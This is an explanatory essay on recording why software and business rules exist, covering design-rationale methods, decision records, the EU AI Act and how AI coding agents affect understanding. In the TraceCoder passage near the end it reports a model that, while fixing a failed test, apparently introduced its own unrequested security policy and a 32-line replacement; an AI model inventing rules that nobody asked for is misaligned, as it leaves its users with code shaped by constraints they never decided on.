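| Nobody intended it | A specification from the time that calls for payment on the same day |

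Dates are important for judging a possible reason. A law that took effect two years after the rule appeared can't be the reason for it, however well the amounts match. An email from ten years later may only be an earlier employee's guess. AI can be very useful in this search because it can compare thousands of tickets and contracts with the history of the code. But it depends on existing records, and Howard points out that it cannot recover a meeting that nobody documented.

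### When a guess becomes the record

Without such evidence, a model can still write a convincing explanation. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model's summary of a COBOL program can be fluent and still completely misinterpret the business logic. There is usually no reliable document to compare the summary with, so the paper proposes combining several automatic checks to decide which summaries an expert should review. A programmer can catch a mistake about what the code does by running it, but no test would reveal a mistake about why the code exists.

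Howard thinks a convincing explanation may be harder to challenge than an obvious gap. If a model's guess is that the payroll exception comes from a statute, the team may keep it out of caution, and if the guess is that the exception is unnecessary, they may delete it.

The guess can then be mistaken for evidence. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, has published advice to save everything the assistant writes about an old program in files that the assistant can later use as a "source of truth." This is convenient, and it is fairly safe for descriptions of what the program does, as long as somebody checks them. But if one of those files contains a guess about motives, the next model will treat it as documentation. In ten years, an employee searching for the reason will find the guess stated confidently in a dated document, and may have no idea that it came from a model.

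The remedy is to label every reason with its status:

- **Documented:** a source from the time gives the reason. The entry names the source and its date.
- **Inferred:** the evidence points to a reason, but no source states it. The entry lists the evidence and any other explanation that still fits.
- **Unknown:** a search found nothing useful. The entry says where people looked.

Cito and Bork (2025), in *Lost in Code Generation*, propose something similar for AI-written software: tools should separate what the code observably does from the rules inferred from it, and link both to the supporting code or tests. In their example, an application calls a paid outside service before checking whether the user has a subscription. The order of the two steps is observable in the code, but the rule that only subscribers should have access is a hypothesis, however obvious it seems, until the application's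 creator or an authoritative policy confirms it.

A confidence score can't replace these labels. The scores in *AgentModernize* reflect how clearly the tool could extract a rule from the code. The one-day delay would probably score "high" because a condition with a fixed amount is easy to read, even though the reason for it would still be unknown.

Labeling also takes work. Someone has to check that each cited source supports the model's explanation, and a busy team may skip the check and mark everything as inferred. Even that would be better than leaving guesses unlabeled, because the next reader would know to be careful.

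### Deciding without the history

In Cito and Bork's example, the creator confirms that only subscribers should have access. That establishes what the rule should be from now on, but not what anyone was thinking when the AI wrote the code. People who ask why an old rule exists often want to know whether to keep it, and they can sometimes decide that without learning anything about its past.

The benefits office could ask its lawyers whether any current law requires the delay, read its present contract with the bank, and find out whether any fraud check still needs the extra day. If none of these requires the delay, the original reason hardly matters. The NRC likewise accepted a new calculation in place of a lost one.

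AI is better suited to this task than to reconstructing motives. The extra arguments in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were a poor guide to the original reasons, but someone reviewing a rule needs sensible points like these for and against it. A model can also search current law for requirements that might apply and trace which other programs depend on the delay.

A rule's history is still useful because people can learn from it what to check, such as a forgotten court order that won't appear in a search of current statutes. The less an organization knows about that history, the more widely it has to look before removing the rule, and the more it needs a way to put the rule back.

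Howard points out that being able to explain a program doesn't give a model authority over what the program should do. If the benefits office keeps the delay, it can record who decided to keep it, when and why. The rule will then have a documented reason again, even if the original one is never found.

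## Recording reasons when decisions are made

The author of nearly any puzzling rule, such as one that holds a benefit payment back for a day, could have written down the reason in a few minutes. Researchers have been trying to get designers and programmers to record their reasons since 1970. They have invented notations, built software and run trials in real organizations. Most of the systems fell out of use, but a few lasted.

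### Notations for an argument

Horst Rittel, a German design theorist, held that planning problems have no objectively correct answer and that people have to settle them by arguing. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, to keep track of the argument. An issue is a question the group has to decide, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. The group resolves an issue by accepting a position, and the rejected positions stay in the record with the arguments against them. Links between issues show, for example, that one is more general than another or has replaced it.

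*Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf, 1997) applies the method to a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks set out to build in 1974, documenting his reasons as he went. One issue was how to exploit the sea breeze, which led to the narrower issue of how to keep the house open to it. Casement windows were one position, with their large opening as an argument for them and the fact that they can corrode as an argument against. Keeping the house open to the breeze also raised the issue of how to keep out moisture and salt spray.

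Allan MacLean and colleagues published an alternative in 1991 called QOC, for "questions, options, criteria." The questions and options resemble the issues and positions in IBIS. The criteria are properties the designer wants, such as a large opening or resistance to corrosion, and a line from each option to a criterion shows whether the option meets it. A later reader can therefore see what the designer was trying to achieve, instead of inferring it from the arguments as in IBIS, and can ask whether it still matters.

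QOC also pushes designers to compare several options, whereas Brooks mostly justified each feature by his objectives without listing alternatives. Comparing more kinds of window might have led him to a better one, but many designers work as he did. Buckingham Shum (1995) concluded from a study of designers that QOC's layout of competing options did not suit them when they were developing a single complex idea in depth.

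*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) describes a different gap in IBIS, which leaves out questions that nobody debates and doesn't show when the answer to one question depends on the answer to another. For example, nobody debates the size of the family that will use a kitchen, but it affects other design decisions. The deleted line in OpenSSL was probably a similar case, because no programmer would have called a meeting to discuss it. Raymond McCall, one of the paper's authors, developed a variant of IBIS that includes undebated questions and links each question to those it influences.

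### What happened in trials

Between 1970 and 1980, several organizations, including the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German parliament, tried IBIS on real work. The projects were generally well funded, but none got past the pilot stage. Fischer and colleagues thought the failures were too many to be a coincidence.

McCall's variant did better at producing a record. In 1984 an American physician spent 11 weeks using it, with supporting software, to set out the arguments about health care policy, and produced the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages. But the physician had been hired to produce that record. For people who were trying to design something, keeping a record was extra work, and many of them declined to do it.

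In 1985 McCall asked two classes of about 20 students each to record their reasons while designing a shopping center in Boulder, Colorado. Once they began to draw the buildings, it was practically impossible to make them continue recording. To check whether the teacher or the project was to blame, two other students documented a housing course taught by a well-known architect. They filled 175 pages, but their record also stopped soon after the drawing began, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk to them.

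*A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (Conklin and Yakemovic, 1991) describes the best-known industrial trial, in which a software team at the computer company NCR used a simple text version of IBIS. Reviews of the field report that people unexpectedly noticed design errors when they later transferred the text to a graphical program, gIBIS, and that catching these errors early saved more than the transfer cost. Conklin and several colleagues later called the trial a limited success. It encouraged him to launch a commercial product, QuestMap, which a few organizations used heavily for a long time before it went off the market.

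Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), watched about 12 software designers from one company try QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria). After a 20-minute lesson, the group had 15 minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. Thirty-one percent of what they said was about the notation, including arguments over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Some of this was due to unfamiliarity. The six who gave ratings scored QOC an average of 5 out of 7 for ease of learning, but only 3 for usefulness in their field.

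Eight months later, none of the designers had used QOC again. Of the seven who gave reasons, five said they had had no opportunity and two called it inappropriate. Most of their work was on new versions of existing software, and management had not asked them to use QOC. None expected to use it in future, partly because it took too much time for the benefit.

#### Do the records answer later questions?

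Even a completed record helps only if it contains what a later reader wants to know. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, gave mechanical designers a record of the reasons behind an earlier design that they had to reuse. The record contained answers to 41 percent of their questions, according to Sutcliffe and Ryan's summary.

Many of the remaining 59 percent of questions were not about reasons, so the result is better than it sounds. The designers also wanted to know how the device worked and what its interfaces were like, which belongs in an ordinary description. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) had found that ordinary design documents, in turn, lack some of the information engineers look for when they modify a design, so a reader needs both kinds of document. For software, a language model can now supply much of the description, so the people who write the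 record can concentrate on the reasons.

### Why people stopped recording

Recording a reason takes work now and usually benefits somebody else years later. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) draw on computer scientist Jonathan Grudin's argument that shared software fails when some people put in the effort and others get the benefit. They think no designer will write good records in case an unknown person someday needs them for an unknown task. This would explain why the physician kept recording reasons and the architecture students did not.

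Formal notations also interrupt thought. Buckingham Shum observed that designers learning QOC had to juggle separating an idea into its parts, deciding what type each part was, giving it a short name and linking it to the rest. The remark "casements are best if the hinges don't rust" is easy to understand in conversation, but on a QOC chart it becomes an option and at least two criteria, with a line to each. Doing this properly may well improve the designers' thinking, as the NCR errors suggest, but it takes attention away from designing the house.

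Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003), in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, compare learning to work this way to becoming fluent in a new language. Their approach, Compendium, relies on a trained facilitator who is already fluent. The facilitator maps the argument on a large screen while the others in the meeting talk, and checks with them that the map is right. Participants benefit immediately because they can see that the group has understood them. The drawback is that every important meeting needs a facilitator, and a decision somebody makes alone will not have one.

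### A tool that engineers kept using

Rolls-Royce, the British aircraft engine maker, used a descendant of IBIS for years. Engineers at the University of Cambridge developed the program, called DRed (Decision Rationale editor). Users draw issues, answers and arguments as boxes on a chart, and each box shows its status, such as whether the designer has accepted or rejected an answer.

The main account of DRed's success is *The Decision Rationale Editor (DRed)*, which the University of Cambridge wrote for a national assessment of how useful its research had been. The university had an incentive to present the results favorably, but the paper's facts about adoption are specific. Rolls-Royce recommended DRed for 19 of the 33 steps in designing the Trent XWB engine. Its service engineers made DRed their standard tool for investigating incidents, including the crash landing of a British Airways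 Boeing 777 at Heathrow in January 2008. Over a year, engineers from several organizations used a growing network of DRed charts to rule out possible causes until one testable hypothesis remained.

DRed avoided several of the earlier problems. An investigator has to keep track of dozens of possible causes anyway, so the chart is useful right away. Designers also needed fewer written reports because they could produce the required one from the chart. Eureka's *Colouring the path to design success* reported that the company had introduced DRed to 600 designers through a two-and-a-half-hour course and made it mandatory for all design reviews. Sutcliffe and Ryan's designers were under no such requirement.

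Evidence on the quality of the records is thinner. *Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes* (Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace, 2006) compared four sets of DRed charts with four older reports that designers had written after finishing the work. The charts averaged nearly two answers per issue and about two arguments per answer, while the reports averaged 1.5 answers and one argument. This fits the idea that people forget rejected options by the time they write a report. But the researchers had developed DRed, and they chose the four sets of charts from a larger group for their detail and accuracy. They don't mention choosing the reports that way.

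The Cambridge team also found that new designers knew what information they needed in only about a third of their queries. A searchable archive would not have been enough for the other queries. AccComp's accountants had a similar problem when they could not ask for functions they did not know existed. Rolls-Royce responded by teaching DRed to its graduate trainees and giving them guidance on which questions to ask.

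### Short notes in place of charts

Software developers have mostly settled on something much simpler. In a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, the programmer Michael Nygard suggested writing a decision record, a short dated note, for each decision that significantly affects a program's structure. It has a title and four parts:

- the context, meaning the circumstances that made a decision necessary
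- the decision
- its status, such as proposed or accepted
- the consequences, including the unwelcome ones

The notes are plain text in the same folder as the code. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new note and marks the old one as superseded without deleting it. Nygard worried, much as Chesterton did, that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a decision can only accept or change it blindly.

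Writing a page of ordinary prose requires none of Buckingham Shum's four tasks, but someone still has to write it, and Nygard's format has no heading for rejected alternatives, so the writer can leave them out. For *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023), Georg Buchgeher and colleagues searched public projects on GitHub and found that use of these records was growing every year but still low. About half of the projects that had any records had no more than five, and many teams had apparently tried the idea and dropped it. Where projects used records systematically, two or more people wrote them over a long period. These counts don't measure whether anybody read the records later or whether they were still true, and there seems to be little evidence on either.

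#### Records drafted by AI

Language models can now do much of the writing by transcribing a meeting and drafting a decision record from it soon after it ends. This makes recording meetings more practical than it was in 2005, when Buckingham Shum and colleagues rightly dismissed simply filming every design meeting because nobody could find anything in the recordings. However, a draft can only contain reasons that somebody said aloud.

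*DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) used thousands of existing records to adapt models to write a decision from its context alone. This could help a team choose, but Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would be a poor way to preserve the team's own reasons.

A more promising design has the model question the programmer before it writes any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant, Aporia, that asks yes-or-no questions five at a time and gives arguments for each answer. In the paper's example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers, and Aporia asks whether to hide the reviewers' names from the authors. The question reminds the programmer to hide the authors' names from the reviewers as well. Aporia stores each answer in an editable list and writes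 a set of tests for each one. Unlike the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions, the list records what a person decided.

Fourteen programmers added features to an existing program, using Aporia for one task and an ordinary planning assistant for another. They understood what the new code did more accurately with Aporia. They also got working code in return for their answers, which deals with Grudin's problem.

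Aporia records programmers' reasons less reliably than their decisions. A comment is optional, so if the programmer just clicks "yes," the only reasoning attached to the answer is Aporia's, and the programmer may have had a different reason or none. The study also tested the people who had made the decisions, not strangers reading the list a few years later. With a "Why?" box, programmers would have to write one more sentence per answer. Some would leave it empty, but that would at least show that they gave no reason.

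### A record for the overtime exception

Suppose the unexplained overtime rule in Howard's payroll office came from a court order, and the office wrote this record when it added the rule in 1986. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | In the pay week that includes December 25, count paid holiday hours as hours worked when calculating overtime for the 31 employees listed in the court order. |
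| Status | In force from November 14, 1986. |
| Authority | Court order of October 3, 1986, paragraph 4. Copy in legal file 86-112. Payroll may not change this rule without the legal department's agreement. |
| Reason | The company promised these employees this overtime when it hired them, then stopped paying it. The court held the company to its promise. |
| Assumptions | The order covers nobody else. Ordinary overtime starts after 40 hours of actual work. Employee numbers do not change. |
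| Rejected alternatives | Paying all staff this way (too expensive). Having clerks adjust the pay by hand (easy to forget once a year). Paying a separate lump sum (the order says the money must count toward pensions). |
| What relies on it | The pension calculation and the December overtime report. |
| Owner | The head of payroll, whoever holds the post. |
| Ends when | No listed employee is still on the payroll, or the court lifts the order. |
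| Test for the ending | Each November, look up all 31 people in the current and former staff files. If any are missing, repair the list. If all 31 have left, notify the owner and the legal department. Never delete the rule automatically. |
| Test of the rule | A listed employee on $10 an hour works 36 hours and has 8 hours of paid holiday. Pay: $460. An unlisted employee with the same hours gets $440. |

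The last entry depends on which hours count toward overtime. For an unlisted employee, only the 36 hours worked count, so all 44 paid hours earn the ordinary rate: 44 × $10 = $440. For a listed employee, all 44 paid hours count, so four earn time and a half: 40 × $10 + 4 × $15 = $460.

A regression test would check only that a new program also pays $460. The November test checks whether the program should still pay that amount. Nobody questioned the B61 bomb's outdated requirement in time. A computer can run the November test, so the check does not depend on someone remembering to open the record.

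The test could also mislead the office if the company moved to a new personnel system that renumbered everyone. A simple search for current employees on the list would then find none, and the office might conclude that the order had lapsed. Requiring the search to find all 31 people somewhere in the records guards against this, and the same risk is the reason to write down the assumption about employee numbers. The order might well still apply in 2026, because a listed employee who was 20 in 1986 would be only 60. An office that assumed the rule was obsolete because of its age could be breaking the law.

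The owner is a post rather than a person because whoever held it in 1986 has presumably retired. If a reorganization abolishes the post, somebody has to reassign its records along with its other duties.

### When is a record worth its cost?

A record like this might take an hour, and no office could write one for every line of code. Fischer and colleagues thought a complete account of a design's reasons was neither possible nor desirable, because some reasoning is unconscious and recording the rest would take too much time from the design. A simple break-even rule helps in deciding what to skip. It is an illustration and has not come out of any trial. Record the reason if

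c < p(R + fL)

Here c is the cost of recording the reason, p is the chance that somebody will need it, R is the cost of reconstructing it later, f is the chance that reconstruction fails, and L is the loss if it does.

For the overtime exception, suppose that c is $100 and p is 10 percent. A search through old files and interviews with retired staff costs $4,000 and fails half the time. If it fails, the office removes the rule by mistake and pays $50,000 in back pay and legal fees. The right-hand side is then

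0.1 × ($4,000 + 0.5 × $50,000) = $2,900

This is 29 times the cost of the record, so recording would pay off even if the chance of needing the reason were about 1 in 290. For the width of a column in a printed report, p might be 1 percent, R $200, f one half and L $100. The right-hand side is then $2.50, which doesn't justify spending an hour recording the reason.

The rule overstates the value of record-keeping, since it assumes that the later reader finds the record and that it answers the question. If that happened only 41 percent of the time, as in Karsenty's study, the $2,900 would shrink to about $1,190. Discounting that saving at 3 percent a year over forty years reduces it to about $365. This is still well above $100 for the court order, but for a less serious decision the saving could be less than the cost of the record. The cost c should also include keeping the record accurate,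 because an outdated record can do harm, as an old description of Power Peg might have done at Knight Capital.

If an AI model can search the files for $400 instead of $4,000, the right-hand side drops only from $2,900 to $2,540, because nearly all of it comes from f, the chance that the search fails. A better model would lower f if the reason is somewhere in the files, but not if nobody wrote it down. AI drafting also reduces c, the cost of recording a reason, so cheap AI is a better argument for recording more reasons than for relying on reconstruction.

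Real organizations don't know these numbers. The nuclear companies that spent tens of millions of dollars on reconstitution learned how large R could be only when they had to pay it. *Design rationale* (Burge, 2008) reviewed more than 30 years of research and found it still uncertain whether recorded reasons are worth the cost of collecting them, partly because many projects had evaluated their systems little or not at all. But even rough guesses help rank decisions, because they direct attention to rules that depend on something outside the code and would be expensive to get wrong.

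The rule also counts costs and benefits to the whole organization, but the programmer who spends the hour gets almost none of the $2,900. A sensible programmer will skip the record unless a manager allows time for it or a reviewer refuses to approve the change without it.

### Where the law requires reasons

A law can also require an organization to record its reasons, whether or not the organization expects to benefit from the records. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV, which includes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and hold it for ten years after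 putting the system on the market.

This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's parliament and member governments agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they agreed on August 2, 2028.

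Annex IV covers much of what a good decision record contains, but it would have helped few of the organizations with the worst problems so far. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would not apply to the payroll exception or to AccComp's depreciation software. The ten-year retention period is also short for processes that can run for forty years. And because the documentation is for regulators, a company that buys a high-risk system receives instructions for use but has no general right to the file explaining its design. Unless it asks for more in the contract, it is in much the same position as the early nuclear companies that bought a plant without the calculations.

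US bank supervisors have asked for similar records for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. Banks were to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand "how the model operates, its limitations, and its key assumptions." In April 2026 the agencies replaced the guidance with a less prescriptive version that does not cover generative AI or AI agents, the systems whose reasoning is hardest to reconstruct.

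Little is known about how well organizations comply. The duties in Annex IV do not apply yet, and American supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential. There is some reason to doubt that organizations comply well, because under comparable duties, Knight Capital's description of its risk controls was partly wrong and GAO did not record why it dropped its modernization plan.

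AI will make compliance harder to judge. Annex IV requires the rationale to be in the file before the product goes on sale, but it doesn't require anyone to write it down when they make the decision. A company could have a model write the whole document in the final week, and it would probably read better than one honestly based on records from the time. To tell the difference, a regulator could pick a single design choice, ask for the dated messages or test results behind it, and then ask the person responsible how they know that its main assumption still holds.

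## Software and processes run by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person approving each step. When an agent writes software, it makes dozens of small design decisions, and the people responsible for the software may never learn that there was a choice to make. A regulator who asks a company why it chose a particular design therefore has less reason to assume that somebody there chose it.

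### A product with no handwritten code

In August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI began building a software product without writing any of its code themselves. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the scripts for managing the project. These came to about a million lines, added through roughly 1,500 changes, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

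The engineers described tasks and judged the results. Agents did the work, sometimes for more than six hours at a stretch, and reviewed one another's changes. People could review changes before they were merged but didn't have to.

An agent can use only what its model learned in training and what it can read during the task. The team first gave Codex one large file of instructions. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the file crowded out the task. It also soon went out of date, so agents could not tell which rules still applied. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents.

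The folder contains design documents and an index of their verification status. It also contains a plan for each complex piece of work, with a log of progress and decisions. Completed plans stay beside the code, much as Nygard recommended for decision records.

Programs check that the documents are current and link to each other correctly. A separate agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match what the code does and proposes corrections. Such an agent could have helped the nuclear company with 165,000 drawings. But when a document and the code disagree, either could be wrong. If an agent broke a rule by mistake and another agent then "corrected" the document, that would erase the best evidence of the mistake. Comparing the two also can't show that a reason has expired, as the B61 bomb's requirement had, because the document and the code would still agree.

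Lopopolo sums up the team's main lesson in a caption: "What Codex can't see doesn't exist." If the engineers agree on a design in a chat, the agents will not follow it until someone puts it in the folder. Lopopolo compares the agents to an employee who joins three months later and never hears about the discussion.

This changes the incentives that made earlier attempts to record reasons fail, because an engineer who writes something down for Codex gets better work from it the same day. However, an agent can follow many instructions without knowing the reasons for them, so a team that writes only what its agents need could end up with a thorough set of rules and few explanations.

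### Can anyone still explain it?

Lopopolo reports speed and output but no defect rates, and no test of whether the engineers could explain the system or predict the effect of a change. The engineers can hardly have read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, three people working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to read a million lines once, which is nearly the whole five months. Lopopolo accepts that the code's style does not always suit people, as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents.

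At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They later wrote their standards into the project and had background agents look for violations. People can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute, so they save a lot of time but learn little about the system.

In the commentary *Harness Engineering* (2026), Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that the measures were aimed at keeping the code maintainable, but saw no verification that the product did what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents operating the application and filming a bug before and after they fix it, but gives no results. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo acknowledges not knowing how coherent the design will remain over several years. The people who started the project may well all still be there,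 so the account can't show what would happen if they left.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about how working with its model, Claude, was affecting them. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. That share has probably risen since, because today's models are much stronger. In the six months before the survey, the longest run of actions that Anthropic's coding agent took without human input had already roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21.

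Some employees described losing knowledge they used to pick up by accident. One said that tracking down a hard bug by hand meant reading a lot of irrelevant code and documents, which gradually taught them how the system worked, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Another sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues, and a senior engineer noticed that junior staff asked for help less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. Asking colleagues is one way new employees learn the reasons for old decisions.

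Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by using it. Not everyone was worried; one engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed. AccComp's accountants did recover theirs, but it took well over a year and help from the vendor. The survey can't show who is right, because its respondents volunteered, were not anonymous and took no test.

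### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code causes later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two terms for what a team may be losing. Cognitive debt is the gap between what the team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. Intent debt is missing or outdated written goals, constraints and rationale.

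Storey's example is a team of students building a product with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. They had not written the reasons down either.

The two debts can occur separately. OpenAI's project may have a good deal of cognitive debt but little intent debt, since so much of its design is in the folder. A small team that knows its program thoroughly but writes nothing down has the opposite problem. When somebody leaves, intent debt turns into cognitive debt, because newcomers have nothing to learn from.

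Storey recommends recording intent when people make decisions and having developers walk colleagues through code they did not write. She warns against letting AI produce explanations that nobody absorbs, because the team would then appear to understand its software and the debt would be harder to notice. She cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong.

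In October 2026, Storey and eight colleagues published a review of what practitioners write about the problem. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 76 sources, mostly articles by individual practitioners. According to these sources, cognitive debt builds up while the code works and the tests pass, and people notice it when they have to change or repair something. In one source's comparison, someone who understands the system fixes a problem in ten minutes, while a system nobody understands requires a four-hour investigation. Another source points out that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues' memories, while the knowledge in an AI session disappears when the session ends. OpenAI's decision logs are partly meant to prevent that loss.

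The review doesn't show how common any of this is. People who write about cognitive debt usually already think it is a problem, and the number of sources peaked the month after a post by Storey popularized the term. The review is more useful for the remedies it collects. Some practitioners never generate more code than they can review in one sitting. One has set up an agent to quiz developers and block a change until they can explain it. Another suggests a quarterly audit that picks out frequently changed files, checks which ones AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Such an audit would supply the figure missing from OpenAI's account.

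*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that some teams hand the maintenance of code they don't understand back to AI. One participant gives the AI a bug to analyze and fix, then runs regression tests. The study concludes that this works around the team's lack of understanding without fixing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. This approach can still be sensible for software that is unimportant or easy to replace.

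### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers attempted two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

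Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it do the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
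| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

Handing over the whole task saved less than five minutes compared with the best-scoring approach. But only a few people used each approach, and they chose it themselves, so those who scored well may simply have been keener to learn.

People in that trial were learning someone else's library, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood their own program. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced better programs faster but did much worse on questions about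 what their code contained and how it behaved.

Next, both groups had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group did better. In the agent group, prior skill made no clear difference to how well the first program worked, but it still predicted how well people understood it. A manager who looks only at finished software therefore can't tell which employees could repair it. Most students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

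*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they wrote by hand and code they produced with an AI chat. Each of the 35 participants, who included professional developers, produced one short piece of code each way, and the researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants searched the code they had written by hand 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

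Not every study has found a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people in which those who used AI understood their tasks about as well as those who didn't, although people who let the AI steer them struggled without it. In another study, of 15 people, an AI assistant improved participants' performance when working on an existing program but not their comprehension of it, though those who checked its work often understood more.

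All these tasks were small, and the three experiments described here tested people in the same session, so they measured learning but not retention. They also used models that are now old. Better models could widen the gap, since people who meet fewer errors have fewer occasions to look closely, as happened with AccComp's depreciation software. The questions were about what code does, and nobody had to explain a decision a year after making it.

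In older experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues summarize, people who offloaded a task to a device did it better but remembered less in a surprise test. When people knew about the test in advance, the memory loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to offload. Telling engineers that a colleague will question them about a file next month may be an easy remedy, since they may likewise pay more attention while an agent writes the file.

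### Tools that keep people involved

Aporia, the programming assistant that asks questions before it writes code, makes people pay attention at the start. Kasibatla and colleagues measured the benefit in a trial by asking programmers to describe from memory what their finished software did, such as which users could see which parts of a submitted paper. With Aporia, 4.7 percent of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 percent with Claude Code, an ordinary agent running on the same model. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the paper itself.

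Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. After using Claude Code, seven of the 14 voiced doubts about their design when the survey asked them to describe it, and some of the programmers had not thought about it until then. Having to describe a program exposed gaps, which is a point in favor of explanation audits even without a special tool.

In *TraceCoder*, Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026) present a tool that records why an AI agent changes its code. The agent writes a program, tests it and repairs whatever fails. Each time a repair changes a piece of code, TraceCoder stores the failed test, the error message and the model's explanation, which a reader can look up. They tried the tool on 30 small programming tasks but not with users. In the better of two setups, an average of 30 percent of the code had such a record. The other 70 percent came from the first draft,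 and TraceCoder stored no reasons for it.

A failed test also doesn't fully explain why code exists. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, a calculator program used a built-in Python function to evaluate expressions. After the program failed a test of the order of operations, the model repairing it introduced a security policy against that function and wrote a 32-line replacement. A later reader could learn from the tags on those lines which test had failed, but not that there was a policy, which apparently came from the model and not from a person. In another of the paper's cases, the test itself was wrong.

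In Storey's prototype, Cognitive Tours, people do the explaining. Developers place goals, decisions, pieces of code and open questions on a map, link them, and write a guided route through them for colleagues. The AI looks for entries that no longer match the code and for recent work that nobody has explained, then asks the developer questions. It never edits the map, and it drafts text only on request. Storey (2026) argues in *Cognitive Tours* that the effort of writing an explanation is part of what creates understanding.

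So far only Storey's own experience supports this. In one evening she made more than 20 AI-assisted changes to the tool and recorded none of them on the map. The next day the automatic AI check reported that she had contradicted a decision record still marked as accepted. A new collaborator who trusted the map would have believed the opposite of what the code did. Storey wrote the new record some days later and found the work tedious, although it helped her when she returned to the project after a break of several weeks. Since even the method's inventor skipped it on a busy evening, other developers will too, so the automatic check may be the method's most valuable part.

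### Keeping the specification and discarding the code

A rival proposal is to stop trying to understand the code. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, asks why anyone should maintain code that nobody reads. People would maintain a specification instead, and an agent would generate a new program from it whenever the specification changed. Di Santi writes the specification as

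S = (R, C, I, T, O)

where R is the requirements, C the conditions that must always hold, I the interfaces with other software, T the tests and O the performance goals. The idea has precedents. Users of GeneXus, an older commercial tool, maintained a description of a business and let the tool generate the program, but GeneXus followed fixed rules, whereas an AI model can produce a different program each time.

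To find out whether the differences mattered, Di Santi had a model write ten programs from one specification for pricing orders and ten from another for deciding who may access a system. The model never saw its earlier attempts. Di Santi ran each program on more than 1,000 test cases, and all 20 passed.

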